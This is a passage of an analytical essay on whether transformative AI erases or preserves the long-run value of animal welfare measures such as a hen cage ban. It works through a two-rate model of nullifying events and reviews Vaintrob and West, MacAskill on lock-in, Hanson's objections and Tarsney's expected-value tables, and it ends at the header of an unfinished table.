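Slow projects were fragile even before anyone worried about AI. A 15-year plan might need steady funding, a stable government, a receptive public and a working regulator. If each of these has a 97% chance of lasting through any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all four last 15 years is 16%. Adding the LEAP panel's arrival rate for transformative AI reduces this to 10%. Ordinary risks still account for most of the chance of failure, so a donor who already accepted them has only a modest new reason to change course. But with Lifland and colleagues' arrival rate, the chance of success drops to about 1 in 60,000. Whether transformative AI is a decisive argument for near-term work therefore depends heavily on the forecast.

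Another objection is that someone who expects the world to change completely within a few years should try to influence the change, instead of providing as much relief as possible beforehand. Harris has some sympathy with this. Of all the responses he lists, he is least optimistic about focusing on immediate results, because a movement that does so may be less likely to have nearly abolished factory farming by the time AI arrives. He thinks abolition matters far more in the long run. This worry depends on the assumption that the state of farming when AI arrives will affect what comes afterwards, so the disagreement is about q.

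### The case for ignoring everything after the arrival

The fullest defence of a q of about zero comes from Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*. They wrote it in about three days at the request of Anima International, an animal protection organisation, and they hold its conclusions lightly. They separate a "normal(ish)" era from a "transformed" one and argue, in effect, as follows:

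1. The world after transformative AI will be very different from today's.
2. For most interventions, we cannot predict how their effects will carry over into it.
3. So the expected value of those effects after the arrival is about zero.

The main example is a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. After AI has transformed the economy, the company might not exist, or might not feel bound by the promise, and people might have no use for eggs or cages. Advocates who expect the promise to hold for ten years should therefore count only the suffering it prevents in those ten years.

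An earlier analysis of Anima International's work in Poland estimated that corporate promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's rough allowance for AI reduces this to nine. If the hazard were constant, these medians would correspond to rates of 1.9% and 7.7% a year. As an even simpler rule, they suggest giving no weight to benefits that arrive more than ten years from now.

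### How different would the world be?

Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animal welfare, challenged the first premise in a comment on the review. He sorted the possible worlds of 2050 into six groups:

1. No physical humans are left.
2. Humans remain but eat entirely different food.
3. Society changes radically, and people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
4. Society changes radically, but McDonald's survives.
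5. Advanced AI turns out to be about as important as the internet.
6. Advanced AI doesn't arrive.

The promise is irrelevant in the first three worlds but could still matter in the last three. Bollard did not find the first three obviously more likely, and certainly not so much more likely that the promise should be considered worthless.

The last two worlds contain no transformative AI, though, so they support a lower λ rather than a higher q. So does a reply by the commenter zdgroff, who gave a probability of over 50% that AI's impact is either more than ten years away or not so radical. Only the fourth world has both transformative AI and a promise that might still count. If all six worlds were equally likely, the fourth would make up a quarter of those in which transformative AI arrives, so q could be at most 0.25.

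Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, gave a much lower figure. He put 65% on the first world, including a 50% chance that everyone dies, and 15% each on the second and the sixth. This leaves 5% for the other three, which limits q to about 0.06. He argued that even the weakest version of artificial general intelligence would mean a huge increase in the number of first-rate researchers, and that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined McDonald's. Michael St Jules objected that most people alive ten years after the arrival would be the same people as before, with much the same tastes. He thinks values change mostly because generations replace one another, and that longer lives could slow this.

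St Jules also pointed out that the survival of McDonald's would not be enough for its promise to matter. If AI makes everyone rich, the extra cost of cage-free eggs becomes trivial, and companies might switch without having promised to. In Tarsney's terms, that is a positive nullifying event. West's reply focused on broken promises. He argued that companies already treat a 40% rise in egg prices as a good enough excuse to break them, so coming under robot management after an upheaval of the global order would surely be a better one.

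Dickens later developed his view in the essay *The future will be weirder than that* (2026), which argues that only two futures are plausible: AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI changes nearly everything. He sees no middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. He criticises advocates who expect AI to make cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) cheap but also expect today's farm lobby to keep it illegal. He argues that a technology that can replace human labour and judgement in every field would not leave the politics of 2026 in place.

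If Dickens is right, the direct effect of the hen ban ends when transformative AI arrives. But this conclusion comes from a prediction about farming, so it doesn't depend on the second premise, that we cannot predict how effects carry over.

### Can anyone predict the effects?

In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In *AGI & Animals Symposium*, Tremlett (2026) hosted a live discussion and posted a summary of the positions, which he had asked the AI model Claude to write. According to that summary, Aidan Kankyoku put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%. Simon Eckerström Liedholm put it at about 30%, mainly because he expected AI to lock in current human values, which permit a great deal of animal suffering. Several voters chose a position at or near 0%, the neutral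 point of the voting scale, because they thought the future could unfold in too many ways for the question to have an answer.

The participants also disagreed about individual laws. Hannah McKay, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, listed the durability of today's laws as an open question. Lee Wall, who had worked on aligning AI with animals' preferences, expected rules on cultivated meat to erode unless something locks them in. Wall put the chance that factory farming will be gone a century after AGI at over 85%, reasoning that the best way to make meat, or something better, probably doesn't involve suffering animals. Another participant, Jo, argued that nobody can know which of today's rules will still matter, because such transitions have no track record. Jo suggested that groups could make different bets, with some fighting bans on meat substitutes and others assuming the bans will become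 irrelevant.

These answers vary widely, which suggests that prediction is difficult, but most participants still found some reason to lean one way. Dickens argues that nobody can predict what strategy a superhuman AI would choose, just as nobody who loses to Magnus Carlsen at chess could have foreseen his moves. But he thinks we can predict that such an AI will speed up almost all kinds of work and, in one way or another, determine the shape of the future. Similarly, a spectator who can't guess any of Carlsen's moves can be confident that he will beat an amateur.

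### From "unpredictable" to "zero"

If the second premise is true, does the third follow? An effect can add nothing to expected value after the arrival in two ways. The world may be the same with or without the ban, or it may be different because of the ban but we have no reason to think it better rather than worse. Both count as nullification, since the definition requires only that the intervention no longer matters in expectation.

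Clancy deliberately treats the two alike. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses a discount rate of 1.4% a year for upheavals that stop expected benefits from occurring. Clancy wanted a broader rate that also covers cases in which nobody can predict the benefits any longer.

Someone who has no idea whether the hen ban will matter after the arrival is in neither situation, because their q lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and its average is above zero. Even a small q can be important. If the ban's yearly value and the rate of nullifying events stay as they are today, the ban is worth 1.6 years of benefits before the arrival under Lifland and colleagues' forecast. A q of 0.06, the most that Dickens's figures allow, would add 5.9 years afterwards. Any q above about 0.016 would make the period after the arrival more important than the period before it. Rounding a small q down to zero therefore matters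 most to the people who expect AI soonest.

West's reply to Bollard supports a weaker conclusion than the review's. He claimed only that advocates should not assume McDonald's promise will keep its value, not that McDonald's would definitely drop it. That is a reason to discount the later effects, perhaps steeply, but not to ignore them.

For the expected effect to be zero, the possible harms have to balance the possible benefits. Vaintrob and West argue that they do, because in a transformed world an intervention could do harm about as easily as good. For example, an AI trained to care about farmed animals in some specific way might keep farms running that would otherwise have closed. West also cites a proposed declaration that gives every being the right not to have its genetic structure modified in harmful ways. If it became permanent, it might stop people from breeding farm animals that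 feel less pain, even though it sounds friendly to animals.

These examples work well for attempts to shape the values of future AI or to write permanent principles, but less well for a ban on cages. As long as there are hens, keeping them out of cages is presumably better for them, so the ban's direct effect is good if it survives the arrival, though it may well not. The indirect effects, on later laws or on people's attitudes to eating animals, may last longer, but their sign is unclear. A cage-free label might lead people to care more about hens, or it might make them comfortable with eating eggs for longer. The ban's expected effect after the arrival may therefore be close to zero, because the direct effect may have ended and nobody knows the sign of the indirect effects.

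The good and bad indirect effects would have to balance almost exactly. Suppose a surviving difference is worth 10,000 years of the ban's benefits if it turns out well and does equal harm if it turns out badly. Its expected value is zero if the two outcomes are equally likely, but if the chance of a good outcome is 50.5%, its expected value is 100 years of benefits, as much as the whole ban is worth without AI.

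Vaintrob and West could correctly answer that nobody can tell 50.5% from 50% in such a matter. But the expected value would then be indefinite rather than zero, and leaving it out of the calculation is a rule for making decisions under ignorance. The rule is sensible in some ways, because without it people could use the enormous stakes to justify almost any project by imagining a tiny advantage. Vaintrob and West reject such arguments and consider effects on the transformed world only when someone can give "a concrete, articulable reason" to expect them.

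The distinction also affects whether to study how today's actions will affect the world after the arrival. Such research would be a waste of time if those actions had no effect, but it could be very valuable if they have effects that we cannot yet predict, because it might show whether the effects are more likely to be good or bad. Vaintrob and West recommend this research, and think the most promising place to look is "lock-ins", decisions that become unusually hard to reverse. The US government, for example, has instructions to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems went on enforcing such a rule, it could keep animal farming profitable after people had stopped eating meat.

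## The arrival of AI as the start of a lasting state

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use the term "attractor state" for a state of the world that is very hard to leave. The world would be in such a state if, for example, AI systems went on buying surplus eggs for centuries after people had stopped eating them. If transformative AI leads to an attractor state, the small part of an intervention's effect that survives AI's arrival may last for thousands of years.

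### Tests for an attractor state

Greaves and MacAskill picture history as a path through the space of all the conditions the world could be in at a single moment. In their 2019 draft, an attractor state is a region of this space that the world, once inside, tends to stay in for an extremely long time. They use the concept to answer the "washing-out hypothesis", the claim that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast that their near-term effects matter most. An action's effects do not wash out quickly if it passes four tests:

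| Test | Part of the two-rate model | In the case of the hen ban |
|---|---|---|
| The world could enter at least two states that it would then stay in for an extremely long time | r1 | AI systems enforce one set of farming rules for millennia, either with cages or without |
| The states differ significantly in average value | v1 | People still keep many hens, and cages make their lives much worse |
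| The world is in none of these states yet but is fairly likely to settle into one in the foreseeable future | λ | AI that can enforce such rules arrives this century |
| Something people can do now changes the probability of the better state | p and q | A ban today makes rules without cages more likely |

The 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calls the same thing a "persistent state" and requires only that the expected time in it is extremely long. A regime with a 99% chance of collapsing within a year and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years meets this definition, because its expected duration is ten million years, but it doesn't meet the earlier one, because it doesn't tend to last. The two-rate formula depends on expected duration, so it fits the 2021 definition.

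Human extinction is their clearest example of a lasting state. They also mention a world government, which would have no foreign rivals to topple it and might use AI-controlled police to prevent revolts. They are less sure about climate change. The harm lasts if a hotter planet is permanently worse to live on, but it is temporary if most of it comes from the cost of adapting.

A state may also last while its value keeps changing. Suppose people settle other planets permanently, but their treatment of animals swings unpredictably between kindness and cruelty. Keeping animals would then be an attractor state, but keeping them kindly would not. A campaign for kinder treatment would have no lasting effect, even though civilisation was secure.

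### How one event can erase and preserve

Call the world good if hens live without cages. Let a be the chance that the world is good after the arrival if it was good just before, and b the chance that it is good afterwards if it was not. On the eve of the arrival, a ban that still makes a difference raises the chance of a good world from 0 to 1. After the arrival, it has raised that chance only from b to a. The share of the difference that survives is therefore

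q = a − b.

The same holds for a ban whose effect just before AI arrives is uncertain. If the ban raises the chance of a good world at that time by ten percentage points, it raises the chance afterwards by ten points times a − b.

The table shows what different values imply for the hen ban, with everything else as in the original example (r0 = 0.01, λ = 0.05, r1 = 0.0001 and a yearly value of 1). The ban's value before the arrival is 16.7 in every row.

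| Case | a | b | q | Post-arrival term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preservation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8,333 | 8,350 |
| Near-erasure | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Near-erasure, cages unlikely | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Full reset | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Backlash | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −417 | −400 |

Near-erasure can be illustrated with 100 equally likely ways for transformative AI to arrive, 99 of which are nullifying events. In 50 of those 99, hens end up without cages whether or not the ban was in force, and in the other 49 they end up in cages either way. In the one remaining case, existing rules stay in place, and the ban determines how hens live for an average of 10,000 years. That case supplies five-sixths of the ban's total value.

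A full reset could be good for hens. If AI made egg substitutes so cheap that cages disappeared everywhere, a and b would both be 1.

In a backlash, a is lower than b, so the ban makes the good outcome less likely. For example, an egg industry that has spent years fighting the ban may be well organised when governments write the rules that AI systems will enforce, and may win a permanent right to use cages. Without the ban, the industry might never have sought that right. Tarsney's nullifying events can reduce a difference to zero but cannot reverse it, so a backlash is not one of them.

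Even a tiny backlash matters when r1 is low. In the example, a q of −0.002 cancels everything the ban achieves before AI arrives. Estimating a and b separately would require getting both right to within a fraction of a percentage point, so it is more practical to ask directly in which cases the ban would decide the outcome, and in which direction.

### Why both states must last

After the arrival, let α be the yearly rate at which the world leaves the good state and β the yearly rate at which it leaves the bad one for the good one. If G is the probability that the world is in the good state, then

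dG/dt = −αG + β(1 − G).

The first part is the outflow from the good state, and the second is the inflow from the bad one. This equation holds both for the history with the ban and for the history without it. Let D be the difference in G between the two histories. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant β and leaves

dD/dt = −(α + β)D, so D(t) = D(0) × exp(−(α + β)t).

This is why an effect fades at the sum of the two rates. After the arrival, that sum is r1.

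Suppose a world without cages is permanent once AI systems enforce it, so α is 0, while a world with cages gives them up about once in 1,000 years, so β is 0.001. Then r1 is also 0.001, and the difference lasts 1,000 years on average, even though the good state lasts forever. The history without the ban has a 63% chance of also becoming cage-free within 1,000 years and a 95% chance within 3,000. With a q of 0.01, the post-arrival term is 8.3 instead of 83.3.

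If the two rates are swapped, the world with cages is permanent and the world without them lasts about 1,000 years. The outlook for hens is far worse, but r1 is again 0.001 and the ban is worth the same as before. People who expect moral progress to continue after AI arrives therefore have a reason to value today's victories less, because later generations would probably have won them anyway.

Making the good state more secure also has limited value if the bad state is temporary. If α and β are both 0.001, removing every threat to the good state halves r1 and doubles the value of a surviving difference. Any further gain would require the bad state to last longer, which nobody who cares about hens would want.

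Even extinction may have a β above zero. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If such replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. These events would take hundreds of millions of years, so they barely change r1 on the timescale of the hen ban, but they matter to estimates of value over the lifetime of the stars.

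The two states can change over time, as long as the difference between the two histories lasts. MacAskill considers whether the United States or China would dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following millennia, but which country won could still affect the expected value of the far future.

### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

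*Persistent Path-Dependence* is an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill wrote it against the view that everything except extinction washes out. He looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that make the future predictably better or worse. His argument has roughly these premises:

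1. Artificial general intelligence will probably arrive this century and greatly accelerate technological progress.
2. It will give people much better means of controlling the future.
3. It will remove many of the disruptions that ended earlier attempts at control.
4. Some people in power will use these means.
5. What lasts will depend on who holds power, and on what they value, when this happens.
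6. People today can tell which outcomes would be better and can make them more likely.

The timing of AI affects only λ. For this premise, MacAskill cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

The premises about control, disruption and the use of power support a low r1. Past rulers died, could not choose the values of their successors, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes after their deaths. MacAskill argues that AI-enforced constitutions, much longer lives and the deliberate design of new minds could remove these limits. New inventions would also upset the established order less often once people had discovered nearly everything. These changes would lower both α and β, since cruel and kind regimes could use the same tools.

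He adds that the instability of history so far is weak evidence against this. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. The comparison supports a low r1 but also suggests a low q, because a player who nudges the ball early in the spin cannot predict where it will land.

MacAskill argues that someone could fix the future for thousands of years without planning that far ahead. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". People in power have commonly tried to suppress their rivals, as in religious persecutions and political purges, and each of them has a reason to extend their control a little further.

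This mechanism could have a large effect. If each period is twice as long as the last, starting with ten years, and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has a 60% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If its chance is only 60% per period, it will probably fall within 30 years. But each period still adds 1.2 times as many expected years as the one before, so the expected duration has no limit unless something else ends the pattern. The same is true for any constant chance of at least 50%. The weak point is the assumption that the chance stays constant as the periods grow longer. If it falls below 50% and stays there, the expected duration is finite.

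The remaining premises concern q. MacAskill's clearest example of dependence on the starting position is the settlement of space. If star systems are easy to defend and belong to whoever reaches them first, the strongest groups at the time of settlement could keep nearly all resources indefinitely. If governments auction star systems instead, the richest groups could do the same. Changing the balance of power or the method of allocation beforehand would therefore change who owns the star systems long afterwards.

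Even decisions made long before AI could have a positive q. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States develops superintelligent AI first, and AI-enforced institutions then embody those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked. This outcome would depend on luck, both in r0 staying low for two and a half centuries and in the United States being the first to develop superintelligent AI.

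He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. As a simple example, suppose the far future is equally likely to be good or bad, and the world at the end of this century is equally likely to be on a good or a bad course. Reducing the variance by a third then means that a good course has a 79% chance of leading to a good far future, while a bad course has a 21% chance. The difference of 58 percentage points plays the same role as a − b.

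That would be a very large carry-over, but it applies to the course of the whole world, not to a particular project. The hen ban's carry-over is this figure multiplied by how much the ban changes that course. If a law has a one in a million chance of moving the world from a bad course to a good one, it raises the chance of a good far future by 0.58 in a million. Even if MacAskill's argument is correct, most laws may still have a q of almost zero.

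A reader of MacAskill's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum summarized the case as the claim that social change will slow greatly, so reaching a good state beforehand is very valuable. This gives a reason to expect a low r1, but it is a reason to act only if people can also influence which state the world is in when change slows.

### Objections

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, criticises an earlier version of the argument. Hanson denies that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, and their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, yet programmers keep changing it and it decays. He also argues that immortality would not let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing with one another. He concludes that MacAskill's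 argument requires a single power that keeps its values and defeats everyone else. He thinks this is plausible only if one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world, which he doubts will happen.

MacAskill partly answers this in the later essay, where his case no longer rests on immortality alone. He proposes that an AI-enforced constitution would include stored copies of the original system, which could check whether its successors had drifted. He also argues that several powers could remain stable side by side if defence were much easier than attack. Whether either would work is a technical and political question.

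Hanson also points out that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This rules out "forever", but in the two-rate model one such event per billion years adds only 0.000000001 to r1, a hundred-thousandth of the rate in the example.

His other route to stability does more to undermine the idea that present choices matter. Even without a takeover, competition might gradually select the values that are best at spreading. The world could then settle permanently on the same values wherever it started, and any difference made today would disappear. That state would last, but there would be no other lasting state, so an intervention could not change where the world ends up.

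Moral agreement could have the same effect. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses Dichotomy, the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or one specific, very high value. The essay treats this view as the main defence of concentrating on existential risk. If everyone who survives eventually reaches the same excellent future, a and b are equal for any intervention that affects the world's quality but not its survival.

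Readers who replied to *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary on the discussion site LessWrong, questioned whether r1 would be low. One compared self-modification and the design of new beings to a faster form of evolution, in which some people would freeze their values but lose to others who could still change. Another argued that distant star systems could not stay in close enough contact to keep from developing differently.

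A strong advantage for defenders would answer the first of these readers, since rigid groups lose only where groups can defeat one another. It would not answer the second, because the inhabitants of a star system can change their minds even when its borders are secure. For values to last, the inhabitants would also have to make their own beliefs or those of their descendants permanent. MacAskill thinks some would do so, out of religious or political zeal or under social pressure. Against this, the LessWrong replies cite people's craving for novelty and the wide variety of things they want from new technology.

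The premise with the least support is that people can predict which changes will make the far future better. Immortality, for instance, might keep tyrants in power or give people time to become wise. MacAskill replies that almost everyone who worries about AI already makes such predictions. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks disempowerment would be bad in the long run must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to allow that prediction but rule out one about, say, American or Chinese dominance.

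This reply works against people who accept the first prediction and reject all others on principle, but it doesn't support any specific prediction. MacAskill does have specific reasons for some predictions. For example, he thinks preventing a global dictatorship is probably good because the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. There is no comparable reason to conclude that a cage ban's indirect effects are good or bad overall.

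### Interventions aimed only at the transition

Some projects do nothing at all until transformative AI arrives. Suppose campaigners persuade a government to promise that any AI system running its farm policy will take the suffering of hens into account. No hen benefits from this promise today, so v0 is 0 and the pre-arrival term disappears. Including p, the chance that the campaign makes the difference, the value is

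V = p × [λ/(r0 + λ)] × q × v1/r1.

Here r0 is the rate at which the promise stops mattering before AI arrives, perhaps because a new government withdraws it or would have made it anyway. The value of q depends on a, the chance of good rules after AI arrives if the promise is in place just before then, and b, the chance if it isn't.

With the other values as in the example, a promise that secures a q of 0.02, twice that of the hen ban, is worth 167 if it succeeds, compared with 100 for the ban. But if nullifying events remain as frequent after the arrival as before, with r1 at 0.01, the promise is worth 1.7 and the ban 17.5, because the ban then does most of its good before the arrival, when the promise does none.

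Greaves and MacAskill make this kind of calculation for a world government. They assume that one has a 1% chance of forming within a century, and that $1 billion of grants for research on good institutions and for preventing war would improve the average life under it by 0.1%. They give this improvement a 0.1% chance of lasting until the end of civilisation. With a quadrillion people still to be born, the $1 billion does as much good as saving ten million lives. That is 100 lives per $10,000, compared with about three if the money were spent on malaria nets. The 0.1% chance of lasting combines q and r1, so it doesn't show whether the improvement is more likely to fail when the government forms or in the centuries afterwards.

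They also suggest that a donor could set up a fund that waits to exert political pressure until world institutions are forming. The donor would then not have to guess today which reforms will matter, although the fund's future managers might misuse the money. They would also have to act in time, because if lock-in escape velocity is real, the decisive contest could be over who holds power in the first ten years, before the technology to hold it for a thousand years exists.

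## How expected value changes with the post-arrival rate

If nullifying events become ten times rarer after transformative AI arrives, a surviving difference with a constant yearly value becomes worth ten times as much. A difference whose yearly value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation that spreads through space, becomes worth ten thousand times as much.

Tarsney gives the most detailed published calculations of this kind. His rate r applies only from the year 3022, so it is a post-arrival rate if transformative AI has arrived by then. In that case, his results also show how the long-term value of an effect depends on r1.

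### Vitamins or pandemic research

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries with spending it on research into pandemics from new pathogens. Based on GiveWell's estimates, the supplements cost about $3,000 per life saved. If each life saved is worth 30 years in good health, the money buys 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The research makes it very slightly more likely that civilisation survives until 3022. Tarsney expresses its value as a multiple of the value of the supplements, so the research is the better choice if this multiple is above 1.

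In the steady state model humanity stays on Earth, and in the cubic growth model it settles the stars. The inputs are:

| Input | Steady state model | Cubic growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of surviving until 3022 (p) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Yearly value on Earth | 6 billion QALYs (600,000 vitamin grants) | 6 billion QALYs (600,000 vitamin grants) |
| Yearly value per settled star | None | 300 million QALYs (30,000 vitamin grants) |
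| Speed of settlement | None | A tenth of the speed of light, starting in 3022 |
| End of the count | After 500 million years | After 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |

With vₑ for the yearly value on Earth, vₛ for the yearly value per star, and n(t) for the number of stars that people have settled by time t, the value of the research in the cubic growth model is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ · n(t)] · exp(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to the end of the count.

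The steady state model drops the term for the stars. Tarsney then calculates both values for a wide range of rates:

| Rate of nullifying events per year (r) | Value in the steady state model | Value in the cubic growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.44 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 4.74 × 10⁷ |
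| 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 1.45 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.19 | 4.49 × 10¹¹ |

From the top row to the bottom, the value of the research rises by six orders of magnitude in the steady state model, where humanity stays on Earth, and by more than 17 in the cubic growth model, where it settles the stars. The research becomes more valuable than the vitamins when the rate falls below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in the steady state model, or one nullifying event every 83 million years on average, and below about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ in the cubic growth model, or one every 7,400 years.

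Tarsney finds the break-even rate for the cubic growth model plausible but not obvious, and the one for the steady state model extremely demanding. Even preventing every catastrophe might not be enough in the steady state model, because positive nullifying events also count. He thinks the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may exceed 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ on its own.

He doesn't choose a best estimate of r. He is fairly confident that it is below 10⁻² for the survival of civilisation, but sees no clear reason to rule out even 10⁻²⁰. Estimating r is difficult partly because aliens could replace an extinct humanity, and plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

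Two printed figures for the cubic growth model need correcting. For a rate of 10⁻⁷, Tarsney's formula gives about 1.15 × 10⁹, not 1.45 × 10⁹. For a rate of 10⁻⁸, a later passage of the accepted manuscript gives 4.39 × 10¹², about ten times the value in the table. The formula agrees with the table. The larger number is probably left over from an older version, since Tarsney's 2019 draft overstated the density of stars outside the Milky Way by a factor of ten and gives 4.38 × 10¹² for the same rate, converted to the later units. Neither error affects the break-even rate, which the published article also gives as 0.000135.

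### Why growth makes the rate matter more

With a constant yearly value, the total is proportional to 1/r. Settlers who move outward at a constant speed reach a distance proportional to t, so the number of stars within that distance grows with t³. Adding up the value over time then gives

∫ t³ · exp(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 6/r⁴.

Halving the rate of nullifying events doubles the average time that the difference lasts. In twice the time, the settlers reach eight times as many stars, so the total is 2 × 8 = 16 times as large, or 2⁴. Likewise, a tenfold reduction in the rate multiplies the total by 10⁴, as the table shows between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

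The fourth-power rule doesn't hold over the whole table. At a rate of 10⁻², a nullifying event usually comes before people have settled many stars, so nearly all the value is on Earth and the two models agree. The yearly value also stays almost constant for a long time after settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way, at about 1.3 million years, because stars beyond it are about 76,000 times sparser. Reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ therefore multiplies the expected value by only about 24. At still lower rates, most of the value comes from stars outside the galaxy, and the fourth-power rule holds again.

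The fourth power also applies only if the difference spreads with the settlers. That is plausible for the survival of civilisation, because every settled star would otherwise have been empty, but much less plausible for a law or a moral norm. If each new settlement chose its own farming rules, a hen ban on Earth would not affect them, so its value would not grow with the number of stars. Tarsney's 17 orders of magnitude are therefore a poor guide to most ordinary interventions.

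At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the research is worth 33,200 vitamin grants in the cubic growth model. Even in this model, 99% of that value comes within about a million years. Tarsney takes this as a reason to think that people who care about the far future should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

### A limit on how long an effect can last

Without an end date, both totals would grow without limit as r approached zero. If the count stops after H years, a constant yearly value v gives

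v × [1 − exp(−rH)]/r,

which can never exceed v × H. The limit begins to matter when r falls to about 1/H. At that point, the total is 63% of the maximum, and even eliminating nullifying events entirely could not double it.

In the steady state model, H is 500 million years, so the limit matters when the rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The research is worth 4.72 vitamin grants at a rate of 10⁻⁹, 5.85 at 10⁻¹⁰, and 6 if no nullifying event ever happens. Someone who thinks humanity will stay on Earth therefore has little reason to care whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

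In his 2019 draft, Tarsney ran the steady state model for five billion years, until the Sun leaves the main sequence, and got a maximum of 200 instead of 6. The longer period accounts for a factor of ten. The rest of the difference comes from a lower benchmark, because the draft compared the research with cash transfers worth only 3,000 QALYs.

When the yearly value grows with the cube of time, the limit on the total is proportional to H⁴. The last stars burn out after 10¹⁴ years, so the limit matters only once the rate falls to around 10⁻¹⁴. If r were zero, Tarsney's stated inputs would make the research worth about 2 × 10³⁴ vitamin grants. He gives about 10⁵⁷ instead, but warns against taking that figure seriously because the model ignores the expansion of the universe and overestimates the number of stars far from Earth.

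### How firm are the break-even rates?

In the cubic growth model, the break-even rate is not very sensitive to the other inputs. Where value is proportional to 1/r⁴, making the research 10,000 times as valuable raises the break-even rate only about tenfold, compared with 10,000-fold in the steady state model. The 2019 draft's easier comparison raised the rate from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the steady state model, but only from 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.82 × 10⁻⁴ in the cubic growth model. Delaying the start of interstellar settlement by 500 years also has little effect, lowering the rate from 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ in Tarsney's published article.

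The value of each star is far less certain. Tarsney's figure of 300 million people per star assumes that humans live on planets somewhat like Earth, and he calls it "more than a little arbitrary". He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that an average star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives at a time if settlers surrounded it with computers that ran simulated minds. Using this estimate would raise the value of the research by more than 15 orders of magnitude at all but the highest rates in the table.

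The deliberately pessimistic value of p has a large effect too. Tarsney mentions two less pessimistic estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity spending implies a p of up to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for $1 million. Todd estimated that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷. Putting these numbers into Tarsney's formulas gives the following break-even rates:

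| Increase in the chance of survival (p) | Break-even rate, steady state model | Break-even rate, cubic growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (Tarsney) | 0.000000012 | 0.000135 |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest) | 0.00048 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁷ (Todd) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On Todd's estimate, the research is better than the vitamins at every rate Tarsney considers plausible, with or without space settlement. The rate still determines how much better the research is, but it no longer affects which grant to choose.

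Tarsney also assumes that the research does no good before 3022. Friedman and colleagues object that preventing extinction would save everyone alive today, which may be reason enough to fund it. They count seven billion people with about 40 years left each, which makes 280 billion QALYs (they write 28 billion by mistake). Multiplying this by Todd's p of 10⁻⁷ gives 28,000 QALYs, nearly three times the value of the vitamin grant, even without counting future generations. But Tarsney's p gives only 0.006 QALYs, so the case for the research then depends entirely on the far future.

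### The hen ban at different post-arrival rates

The hen ban, unlike the pandemic research in Tarsney's models, does some good before the period with the uncertain rate begins, so its total value has a minimum that doesn't depend on r1.

The table uses the two-rate formula with the earlier illustrative values: r0 = 0.01, λ = 0.05, q = 0.01 and a yearly value of 1 before and after the arrival. The pre-arrival term is 16.7 in every row. The last column assumes that the ban can make a difference for at most 10,000 years after the arrival, perhaps because nobody will keep hens after that.

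| Post-arrival rate (r1) | Post-arrival term | Total | Share of the total that comes after the arrival | Total with a 10,000-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
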